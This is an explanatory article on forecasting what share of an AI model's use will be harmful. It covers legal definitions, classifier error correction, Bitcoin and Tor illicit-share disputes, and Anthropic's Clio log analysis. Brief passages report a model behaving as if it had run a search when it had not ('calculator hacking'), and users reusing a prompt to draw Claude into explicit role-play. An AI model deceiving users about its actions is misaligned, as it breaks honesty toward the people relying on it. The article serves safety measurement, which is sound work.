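# Forecasting how an AI model will be used, and how much of that use will be harmful, before release

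## What it means to forecast how a model will be used

Forecasting the use of an AI model means estimating, before its release, what people will do with it and in what proportions. Most of these models are general-purpose, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on request. The same model can help with a tax return, a school essay or a fraudulent email. The developer learns the actual proportions only after release, from usage logs, which are records of real interactions that companies usually analyse in aggregate. By then the developer has decided how strict to make the safeguards, whom to give access and whether to release the model.

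Realized use is what people do with a model after release. The model's use distribution is the proportional breakdown of that use by purpose, user and situation. The harmful share is the proportion of all use that is harmful, so forecasting it also requires forecasting ordinary use, which makes up most of the total.

Intended use means the purposes for which the developer designs and offers the model. It is easier to know because the developer chose it and can state it exactly on the day of release.

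### The distinction in law

The EU AI Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse. *Article 3* defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider has in mind, as specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from that purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A lawyer can determine the intended purpose from the provider's documents, but identifying foreseeable misuse requires knowledge of how people behave.

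Product-safety practice made the same distinction earlier. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, links foreseeable misuse to "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children and elderly people. Under the guide, designers should account for such behaviour even when the supplier thinks customers are using the product wrongly. Unlike the Act, the guide lets generally understood patterns of usage define the intended use when a product comes without information. Under the Act, the intended purpose remains whatever the provider wrote down, however customers behave.

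Misuse in this legal sense is not the same as harm. Asking a coding assistant for a birthday poem is outside its intended purpose but harmless, while asking a writing assistant for an email to coax a pensioner into sending money is harmful but within its intended purpose. The mismatch is greater for general-purpose systems, which the Act defines by their capability to serve a variety of purposes, because fewer uses fall outside a broader stated purpose. Estimating the share of use that is harmful therefore requires a separate definition of harm, usually the developer's rules on prohibited use.

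Neither definition specifies a frequency, so misuse that "may result" from predictable behavior counts whether one person or a million people would engage in it. Frequency matters to the assessment of risk, which Article 3 defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under foreseeable misuse, and separately to evaluate other risks using data gathered after sale. In effect, a provider must write down a forecast and later examine actual use, though Article 9 prescribes no method for estimating how often people will misuse a system. These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk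 systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

The same regulation adds a ban on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling such a system applies if it is intended to generate this material, or if its design makes that output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct "observed or reported misuse". The provision thus separates what the provider intended, what it should have expected and what users actually did.

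### Why the intended use is a poor guide

Users of a general-purpose model choose its purpose with each request. The developer's description of the model influences who signs up and what they try first, but it does not determine the share of use that goes to each purpose, and those shares can change quickly.

Anthropic (2026) measured such a movement in its Economic Index, a recurring analysis of how people use Claude. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of the Claude.ai website rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays and reports that rising sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users. Personal matters made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. Some of that gap may reflect who leaves, because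 the older group includes only people who stayed. None of this use is harmful, but a harmful category that makes up half a percent of requests could double without being noticeable beside seven-point shifts in the largest categories.

New users can raise the harmful-request rate, meaning the share of requests that seek something harmful, even if no one changes their habits. For example, if 0.4% of established users' requests and 1% of newcomers' requests are harmful, the overall rate rises from 0.46% to 0.70% when newcomers' share of requests grows from 10% to 50%.

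Price and access also affect which tasks reach which model, even among one company's customers. Anthropic's paying customers can choose between cheaper models and Opus, its most capable class, which uses up their allowance faster. They chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks but 45% of educational ones, and Anthropic suggests that students may be more careful with their limits. Customers who connect their own software to Claude pay by the amount of text processed, and their choice of model depended about twice as strongly on the value of the task.

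Restricting access to a model affects both the number of harmful requests and the total number of requests. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which measures that keep capabilities away from bad actors also tend to hinder good uses. If a higher price drives away half of a model's ordinary users and none of its determined misusers, a harmful-request rate of 0.5% becomes about 1%, although the number of harmful requests has not changed.

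Logs from an earlier model help a forecaster more than a product description alone, but they describe a period that has ended. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), an OpenAI study that replays past conversations to unreleased models, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues warn that usage distributions "are not fixed". They point to new applications, world events, outside tools that connect to the model, seasonal habits and changes in privacy settings, which alter the data available to the forecaster. A shift in use is any such difference between the period the data came from and the period being forecast.

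### Requests and responses

A harmful response usually takes two things: a person who asks and a model that complies. The harmful-output rate, the share of a model's responses that are themselves harmful or break policy, therefore splits into factors. Write $q$ for the harmful-request rate, $c$ for the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests, and $s$ for the rate at which harmless requests draw harmful responses anyway. Then

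$$\text{harmful-output rate} = q\,c + (1-q)\,s.$$

We first assume that $s$ is zero. If 0.5% of requests are harmful and the model complies with 2% of those, then 500 of every 100,000 requests are harmful and the model fulfils 10 of them. The developer then adds a feature, such as image editing, that attracts different users. Harmful requests rise to 2% of the total, while better safety training cuts compliance with them to 1%, so the model now fulfils 20 of the 2,000 harmful requests in every 100,000. A test that put the same harmful requests to both versions would show that the new one complies half as often, even though it produces twice as many harmful responses per 100,000 requests in actual use.

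Most testing before release helps estimate $c$. But $c$ also depends on the mix of harmful requests the model receives, because it is an average over them. For example, a model might comply with 0.1% of requests for weapons instructions and 10% of requests for abusive insults. If 80% of harmful requests are for weapons instructions and 20% are for insults, $c$ is about 2%. If the requests are split evenly, $c$ is about 5%, even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

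The factors also affect each other. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024), a study of toxic language in chat logs, found that toxicity was often high at the start of a conversation because users asked for it outright, and that it fell in later turns partly because the model refused and the user gave up. If the model had complied, some of those users would presumably have kept talking, and the log would contain more harmful requests. The study also found follow-ups such as "Tell me more", which ask for more of the same in harmless words, so judging each message alone would miss them.

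Models can also respond harmfully to harmless requests, at the rate $s$. The same study records models responding toxically when the user had suggested nothing of the kind. Williams and colleagues describe a more recent example, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, a small deception the user didn't ask for. In real traffic to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, this occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. It is much milder than helping a fraudster, but the second term can matter a great deal because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. In the worked example, an $s$ of only one in 10,000 would add about 10 harmful responses per 100,000, which no forecast of who will misuse the model would catch. That is as many as all the harmful requests produced in the first version.

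Published figures often cover only user messages or only model responses, or cover both in a form that can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from several chatbot platforms, 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations contained toxic content from the user and 3.0% to 5.8% contained a toxic response, depending on the detector used. Dividing the second figure by the first does not give a compliance rate, because a user who swears at a chatbot has written something toxic without requesting anything toxic. Some of the toxic responses may also be in conversations where the user wrote nothing toxic.

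### The unit of counting

The harmful share of use is undefined until one specifies whether it is a share of users, messages or something else. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) illustrates the difference, although it concerns users in distress rather than harmful use. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages did. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicidal thoughts, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, with slightly different definitions for the two counts. The user figures are three to seven times the message figures because one message is enough to count a user, while all of that user's ordinary messages still add to the message total. The share of users also depends on the period measured,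 since more people will have at least one such week over a year.

Some kinds of use are concentrated among a small share of users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study of emotional conversations with the chatbot, examined about 6,000 of its most active users and found that most rarely or never triggered the study's classifiers. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a small number of people did so in at least half of their conversations. This evidence is about emotional use, and whether harmful requests are similarly concentrated is a separate empirical question.

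The accuracy of a forecast of "1% harmful use" can depend on whether it means users or messages, which the forecast doesn't specify. Suppose a model has 10,000 users in a week. Of these, 90 send 20 messages each, one of them harmful, 10 send 400 messages each, half of them harmful, and the rest send 20 harmless messages each. About 1.0% of users and 1.0% of messages are then harmful, but the ten heavy users wrote 96% of the harmful messages. If the developer bans those ten accounts, the harmful share falls to 0.9% of users and 0.045% of messages. The forecast would then be nearly right for users but more than twenty times too high for messages.

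Other products need different units, such as images for an image generator or money for a payment system. People disagree about what share of Bitcoin payments is illicit partly because they divide by different totals.

### Severity, and what the model adds

Measuring harmful use as a share of all use gives every harmful item equal weight. Among 100,000 items, ten rude poems and ten sets of working instructions for a nerve agent would each give a share of 10 per 100,000. Anderljung and Hazell cite researchers who used a drug-discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. In a log of everything chemists do with such a model, that project might appear as only a few sessions. This is why the definitions of risk in the AI Act and the ISO/IEC guide combine probability with severity.

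A harmful output is also different from the harm it may lead to. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages in which someone gains a capability, uses it to do damage, and then faces consequences while victims get whatever remedy they can. A sexual deepfake that a social network detects and blocks does less damage than one that spreads, but both count equally towards the image generator's harmful-output rate.

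A share also doesn't measure what would have happened without the model. Some fraudsters who ask for a phishing email would otherwise have written one themselves, and the model saves them ten minutes. Others could not have written a convincing one in the victim's language. Their requests look identical in a log. Measuring the difference requires a comparison with people who lack the model, and they don't appear in its usage logs. A share doesn't measure volume either. If the harmful share of messages halves while total use triples, the number of harmful messages rises by half.

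### Classifier error at low prevalence

Logs contain millions of conversations, so companies do most of the counting with classifiers, which are programs that label each item as harmful or not. Increasingly, the classifier is a language model used as a grader. Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the fraction of harmful items it flags, and specificity is the fraction of harmless items it does not flag.

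Suppose that 0.1% of items are harmful and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless items, or 999. That makes 1,089 flagged items, about 1.09% of the total, of which only about 8% are harmful. Reporting the flagged share as the harmful share would overstate it about elevenfold. OpenAI makes the same point about its distress figures by noting that, if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

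Epidemiologists have had a correction for this since 1978, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review. Let $p$ be the true prevalence, $p^*$ the flagged share, $\alpha$ the sensitivity and $\beta$ the specificity. Flags come from harmful items that the classifier catches and harmless ones that it mislabels, so $p^* = \alpha p + (1-\beta)(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives

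$$p = \frac{p^* + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}.$$

With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.01089 − 0.01 = 0.00089, the denominator is 0.89, and the formula returns the true 0.1%. The trouble is that the numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal quantities, so a slight error in the assumed specificity changes the answer out of all proportion:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected estimate of the harmful share of items |
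|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% (impossible) |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.2% | 0.32% |

Raising the assumed specificity from 99.0% to 99.1% doubles the estimate. Lowering it to 98.9% produces a negative share, which Edwards and colleagues read as a sign that the assumed error rates could not have generated the observed data. Sensitivity matters far less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% would raise the estimate from 0.10% to 0.11%.

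Collecting more logs does not solve this problem, because most of the uncertainty in the corrected estimate comes from the validation set, the items that people have labelled by hand to find out how often the classifier errs. With a million logged items, random sampling error in the flagged share adds only about 0.01 percentage points of uncertainty. If specificity is estimated from 1,000 hand-labelled harmless items, the corrected share has a standard error of about 0.35 points, more than three times the true share. Reducing that error to 0.1 points, still as large as the true share, takes about 12,500 such items.

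An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how uncertain a corrected rate can be, even with a good test. In an East African health survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the rate to 2.4%. But the specificity came from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 3.7 points.

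The same formula is now used for AI graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it with error rates estimated from a calibration set and adds a way to choose that set to reduce the uncertainty. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator, $\alpha + \beta - 1$, is small, and reusing one calibration across several models assumes that the grader makes the same errors on each of them. That assumption is doubtful in forecasting, because a release brings a new model and new users. If the new users include more novelists who write about murder, or more nurses who ask about overdoses, the grader will raise more false alarms, and an increase of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate is enough to make harmful use appear to double.

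False alarms can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer predicts that 0.1% of items will be harmful and the true figure is 0.2%. The multiplicative error, the larger figure divided by the smaller, is 2×. If the developer instead compares the shares flagged by the 99%-specific classifier, the figures are 1.09% and 1.18%, and the error appears to be only 1.08×, because false flags add about one percentage point to both.

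How much this affects a given study depends on its graders. Williams and colleagues say that their reported rates are the outputs of fixed measuring procedures, which they validated but which may be imperfect. Their low rates do limit how many false flags there could be. The grader flagged calculator hacking at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000, so even if every flag was false, its specificity on that traffic was at least about 99.96%, far better than in the example here. The rate alone doesn't show how many of the 35.2 were real.

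## Bitcoin and Tor: why estimates of the illicit share disagree

Bitcoin, a digital currency, and Tor, a network for using the internet anonymously, both have many lawful uses, and criminals adopted both early. Researchers have had years of actual use to study and still disagree about how much of that use is illicit. Estimates for cryptocurrency payments range from under 1% to 46%. For Tor, one estimate is 7% of users and another is 94% of requests. Much of the disagreement comes from choices about what to count, which a forecaster also has to make.

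### From known criminals to a quarter of Bitcoin's users

Every Bitcoin payment appears in a public ledger, the blockchain, which shows the sending and receiving addresses but no names. In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) took the whole ledger from January 2009 to April 2017 and grouped its addresses into users, assuming that addresses funding the same payment belong to one person. This gave them about 106 million users, which is probably too many because the method can count one person as several.

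They then looked for users with documented links to illegal trade. They identified 1,016 from court records and news reports of police seizures. Just over six million more had exchanged bitcoin with the central accounts of 17 darknet marketplaces, anonymous websites that sell drugs and other illegal goods. They found another 448 through darknet forums, where sellers post their payment addresses. These known users accounted for 5.9% of all users, 32% of transactions and 13% of the dollar value.

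Two methods extended the count to illegal users nobody had caught. The first used the network of payments. It started with the known illegal users in one community and everyone else in another, moved anyone who traded disproportionately with the other community into it, and repeated this until nobody moved. The second, a statistical model called detection-controlled estimation, jointly estimates how likely a user is to be mainly involved in illegal activity and how likely an illegal user is to be detected. Its inputs include whether a user paid for "tumbling", a service that swaps coins to hide their origin, and how many darknet markets were open when the user traded.

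The network method classed 29% of users as illegal and the statistical model 23%, an average of 26%. Both methods classed about 46% of transactions as illegal. The average share by dollar value was lower, at 23%, because illegal users made smaller payments.

The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods start from the same sample, which consists almost entirely of marketplace customers. Foley and colleagues expect to miss crimes that look different from marketplace purchases, such as some money laundering and ransomware. Both methods also classify users rather than payments, so if someone mostly buys drugs, their payment for web hosting counts as illegal, while a mostly lawful user's one drug purchase counts as legal.

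Use also changed greatly over the period these averages cover. At the start of 2016 there were about 21 million illegal users and 21 million legal ones. By April 2017 there were about 27 million illegal users and 77 million legal ones, as investors and speculators arrived. A forecaster who assumed in early 2016 that the illegal share of users would stay at one half would have overestimated it by about 2×, even though the number of illegal users grew by almost 30%.

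### The same illicit payments over a different total

Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, reached a much lower figure. They matched addresses to 1,043 known organisations, including 393 exchanges (where people trade bitcoin for other currencies) and 151 darknet markets and other illegal services. They removed transfers that people make to themselves, to collect change or to hide a trail, which made up 90% of the raw volume. Illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of the remaining volume at the end of 2020. About 80% of the remaining volume involved exchanges or probable trading desks.

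Makarov and Schoar compare this 3% with the earlier 46%, which is about fifteen times as large. But the 46% is a share of transactions and the 3% is a share of value, so the closer comparison is with 23%, the earlier share of value. The two studies also treat exchanges differently. Foley and colleagues removed 88 million exchange transactions because they wanted to measure payments for goods and services.

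Suppose $1,000 of real volume passes over the network, divided as Makarov and Schoar found. Exchange-related transfers account for $800, while illegal transactions, scams and gambling together account for at most $30, or 3% of the total. If we leave out the exchange-related transfers, the total falls to $200, and the same $30 is 15% of it.

| Estimate | Illicit share | Increase over the row above |
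|---|---|---|
| Makarov and Schoar, by value, exchanges included | under 3% | |
| The same payments, exchanges excluded | under 15% | 5× |
| Foley and colleagues, by value, exchanges excluded | 23% | at least 1.5× |
| Foley and colleagues, by number of transactions | 46% | 2× |

Only the difference between 15% and 23% has to come from different estimates of illicit payments themselves, and some of that may be because the studies cover different years. Makarov and Schoar argue that the network method overstates illegal volume because it treats the short-lived addresses that criminals use to hide a trail as real users. Their own method can understate it, because an illegal service whose addresses nobody has identified goes into their "other" category, and they acknowledge that identification is incomplete "almost by design".

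Both totals are valid, because exchange trading should be left out when studying what people buy with bitcoin but included when studying what drives demand for it. An AI developer similarly has to decide whether to count automated traffic from business customers, which could dominate a count of requests and make misuse by individuals look negligible.

### Why counts of known addresses keep rising

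Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, produces the best-known annual estimate by adding up what known illicit addresses received. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) put the total for 2024 at $40.9 billion, or 0.14% of transaction volume. That volume covers many cryptocurrencies and includes transfers to and from exchanges, but only where Chainalysis can identify at least one party. Fortune (2026) reported that the illicit share rose slightly in 2025 but stayed below 1%. Stablecoins, which are tokens usually pegged to the dollar, carried 84% of the illicit volume, so the estimate is no longer mainly about Bitcoin.

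The method gives a lower bound because it treats an address as lawful until someone links it to a crime. It also leaves out most ordinary crime paid for in cryptocurrency, such as conventional drug trafficking, because those payments look like any others on the blockchain. When investigators identify an address, Chainalysis adds its past receipts to the estimates for earlier years. For example, after a court convicted the former head of the exchange FTX of fraud, Chainalysis added $8.7 billion to its figure for 2022.

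These revisions are large. Chainalysis first put illicit receipts for 2023 at $24.2 billion and a year later at $46.1 billion, 1.9 times as much. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* reports that Chainalysis raised its figure for 2024 from $40.9 billion to $57.2 billion. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that a competitor, TRM Labs, raised its estimate for 2023 from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion. The increases come partly from better detection, but Chainalysis also began to include some suspected addresses that it has not documented.

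The newest year therefore looks too low beside older ones. In early 2025, illicit receipts appeared to have fallen from $46.1 billion in 2023 to $40.9 billion in 2024, but Chainalysis has since revised the 2024 figure to well above $46.1 billion. Its estimate for a given year had grown by an average of 25% by the next annual report, so it had said that the 2024 total could pass $51 billion. That was within about 12% of the revised figure, which suggests that a forecaster with a record of past revisions can correct for part of the undercount.

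Foley and colleagues instead estimated the undetected cases directly. They estimated more than four times as many illegal users as they had identified, but only 1.8 times the dollar value. Using a single multiplier for undetected cases would have made at least one of the two estimates badly wrong.

### Tor: users, sites and lookups

Tor passes traffic through a chain of volunteer-run computers, called relays, so that no single relay can link a user to the website they visit. People can use it to reach the ordinary web or hidden services, which are sites that exist only inside the network and whose operators are also anonymous.

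In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately*, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) collected data at the relays where users enter the network. In an average country on an average day, about 6.7% of users connected to hidden services. The researchers treated this as the share who were probably malicious. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner cites earlier studies that found that much hidden-service traffic went to illegal markets and child abuse imagery.

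Jardine and colleagues found that the illicit share of Tor use was about 7.8% in countries classed as "free" and 4.8% in those classed as "not free", where a larger proportion of users visited the ordinary web.

Visiting a hidden service is only a rough indicator of harm. Using it as a measure counts a whistleblower who sends documents to a newspaper's hidden service and misses someone who uses Tor to attack an ordinary website. Such attacks can make up most of the requests counted. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reports in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94% of the requests it saw coming through Tor were malicious, meaning automated requests designed to harm its customers. The share of malicious users could still be small, because one attacker's program can send more requests than thousands of people reading the news.

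The figure that drew the most attention is based on yet another measure, the number of times hidden services are looked up. Before a user visits a hidden service, their software looks up its contact details in a directory spread across about 3,000 relays. For *The Tor Dark Net*, Owen and Savage (2015) ran 40 relays for six months and recorded these lookups. Towards the end, they downloaded text from the sites they could reach and sorted the sites by hand. Sites whose titles indicated sexual abuse, typically of minors, made up 2% of the sites and received more than 80% of the lookups.

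The Tor Project, which maintains the software, objected when Owen first presented the results in late 2014. In a statement that Nick Mathewson posted under the title *Tor: 80 percent of ??? percent of 1-2 percent abusive*, it pointed out that hidden services carried only about 1.5% of Tor's traffic. If lookups were proportional to traffic, abuse sites' 80% share of lookups would amount to 1.2% of all Tor traffic. Lookups aren't proportional to traffic, so 1.2% is no better an estimate of the traffic share than 80% is, but the calculation shows how little one can infer about Tor as a whole from the 80% figure. The Tor Project also noted that nearly all the sites had disappeared before Owen scanned them. Abuse sites might have been overrepresented among those left because they lasted longer.

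The number of lookups is also a poor measure of the number of people. Mathewson explains in *Some thoughts on Hidden Services* that someone who spends hours on one site makes about one lookup, while someone who spends a second on each of 100 sites makes about 100. Bugs in older versions of Tor also caused many extra lookups for sites that were unreliable or gone. Owen and Savage recorded between about 250,000 and 680,000 lookups a day for each of four defunct addresses that had once controlled a network of infected computers, compared with 168,000 for an abuse site on their list of popular services. They left the defunct addresses out of the 80%, which covers only websites they could download and classify.

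Mathewson suspected that programs, perhaps run by an organisation fighting abuse, made a very large number of the lookups. Owen and Savage answered that a crawler would probably make one lookup per site per day, so even daily visits by every national police force would add few lookups. But Tor forgets a site's details when the software restarts, so a crawler that restarted Tor for every visit would make a new lookup each time. In ITPro's *Majority of hidden Tor site requests lead to child abuse images*, Owen said of the split between people and programs, "We simply don't know."

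The 80% is therefore good evidence that abuse sites attracted lookups far out of proportion to their number, but weak evidence about how many people visited them. Anyone who visits an abuse site on the hidden network is visiting a hidden service, so if the later 6.7% also held during Owen and Savage's study, at most 6.7% of users could have visited such a site on an average day.

### Terms to settle before forecasting

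A developer can avoid much of this trouble by writing down what would make its forecast right or wrong. It should define both the numerator and the denominator, for example conversations that break the rules divided by all conversations on the company's own website, and state whether automated traffic is included.

A definition of harm should be dated, because what it covers can change. Chainalysis's illicit total for 2025 was at least $154 billion, and Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026) reports that entities under sanctions received at least $104 billion of it, up 694% in a year. These figures imply that everything else rose by only about a tenth. A forecaster who predicted theft, fraud and drug sales perfectly would still have missed most of the increase, which came from a category that governments can enlarge by adding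 names to a sanctions list. A developer can change its rules on prohibited use just as suddenly, so a forecast should specify which version it applies.

Forecasters should also state whether their forecast covers all harmful use or only what the company detects, and when someone will check it. A prediction of $24.2 billion for 2023 would have looked correct in early 2024 and off by a factor of 1.9 a year later. AI developers can look for undetected harmful use more directly than people who study blockchains, who can't ask the owner of a random address what a payment was for. Where privacy rules allow, developers can draw a random sample of conversations from their own logs and have people read them, whether or not a classifier flagged them. If 0.5% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 20,000 would contain about 100 harmful ones, and the estimate would have a standard error of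 about 0.05 percentage points. Reviewers would still miss users who disguise what they want.

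## What usage logs show about Claude, ChatGPT and open-weight models

Reading a random sample of conversations is the most direct way to measure harmful use, but it would expose what users write about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and reviewers would have to read distressing material. They could also read only a small fraction of the millions of messages that arrive each day. Anthropic instead has Claude read the conversations and shows its analysts summaries of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system.

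### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Suppose someone asks Claude why the checkout page of their online shop keeps crashing. Clio first extracts attributes of the conversation, called "facets". A program computes some directly, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude answers a question about the conversation. If the question is what task the user wants done, Claude might write "fix an error in a shop's checkout page".

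Clio then converts that short description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters, which puts the checkout problem with other requests to repair websites. Claude reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. Clio then groups the clusters into a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad headings at the top and thousands of narrow ones below. An analyst can see how much of the sample falls under each heading and how other facets, such as refusals, vary between clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

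Clio protects privacy at several points. Claude has instructions to leave private details out of the description of each conversation and the summary of each cluster. Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then checks the remaining summaries and removes any that could identify a person or a small group, such as a village of 100 people. When Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the clusters that analysts would see.

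The minimum cluster size also hides rare misuse. If five people found a way to get weapons instructions out of Claude, their conversations would probably be too few to form a cluster of their own. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the size threshold and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues warn that even then, Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

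Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to measure large categories but could badly distort small ones. There were probably about 20 categories, since random guessing was right 5% of the time. If the 6% of errors were spread evenly over the wrong categories, one that really held 10% of conversations would appear to hold 9.7%, while one that really held 0.1% would appear to hold 0.4%, about four times its true share.

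### Coordinated abuse and missed violations

Some abuse can't be detected from any single conversation. In September 2024, Anthropic found a cluster in which many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, which the rules prohibit. A count of rule-breaking conversations would have missed the network. Using Clio, Anthropic also found accounts that used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before removing them.

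Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They had Claude rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so clusters that Claude rated as more concerning generally had a larger share of their conversations flagged. But the correlation would have been the same if the classifiers had flagged half as many conversations in every cluster, so it doesn't show whether they flagged the right share overall.

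In some of the disagreements, the classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, probably because CVs are full of personal information. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. In other cases, they missed content they should have flagged. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

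Such differences in sensitivity can create a false trend. If 1,000 conversations all broke the rules, 800 of them about novels and 200 of them role-play, the classifiers would flag 542 at those rates. With 200 about novels and 800 role-play, they would flag 368. Misuse would appear to have fallen by about a third, although the number of violations had not changed.

The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't detect violations that both Claude and the classifiers miss. Claude may still have refused a request that the classifiers failed to flag.

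### What people use Claude for

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to analyze one million conversations from the free and individual paid versions of Claude.ai. The largest category, web and mobile app development, made up just over 10%. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the same work, reports that education accounted for more than 7% and business strategy and operations for nearly 6%. The rest was spread over thousands of narrower uses, including dream interpretation and crossword hints. The figures exclude business subscriptions and customers who connect their own software to Claude.

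Use has become more varied since then. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026. Use also varies by day of the week. For its June 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous sampling and found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. That difference is about twice the seven-point rise in personal use that Anthropic had earlier reported for November to February. At weekends people asked more about medical problems and investments and sought more emotional support. These uses need different safeguards from making slide decks.

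The number of prompts it takes to produce the same output also depends on the product. When people write a blog post with Claude in a chat window or in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the median session that produces a blog post has a single human prompt. If the post were propaganda, someone counting harmful prompts could count it 13 times in chat or Cowork but only once in Claude Code.

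The 2026 US midterms provide a rare before-and-after comparison. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October, reports on 250,000 conversations from a recent week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Anthropic expected both shares to rise but did not say by how much. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that they had reached about 10% and more than 5% by Election Day in November. A forecaster who assumed October's shares would hold would have underestimated the share for politics by a factor of about 1.7 and the share for elections by a factor of about 10, even though the election date was known years in advance.

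Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations in the October sample. If that is a share of all 250,000, it amounts to five conversations. Allowing only for chance, a count of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.0006% and 0.005%. A forecast based on this rate also has to allow for far more election traffic later. If violations stayed at about 1 in 250 election conversations, they would have reached 0.02% of all conversations on Election Day. Anthropic reports that misuse remained rare, which is compatible with a tenfold rise because the starting rate was so low.

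### Outside researchers and the wording of questions

In 2026 Anthropic let outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) study its usage data through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations people were delegating consequential tasks, which it defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves.

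The results depend heavily on how a researcher words the question, and no one can read the underlying conversations to catch a mistake. Anthropic's teams revise their questions over weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A classifier for harmful requests could fail in the same way if its developer tuned it on public data.

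Anthropic told the researchers about most of the rule-breaking their categories revealed, but altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. These edits affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. The loss is small for research on how people work with AI, but it could be serious for an estimate of harmful use, because the harmful share may be well under 1%.

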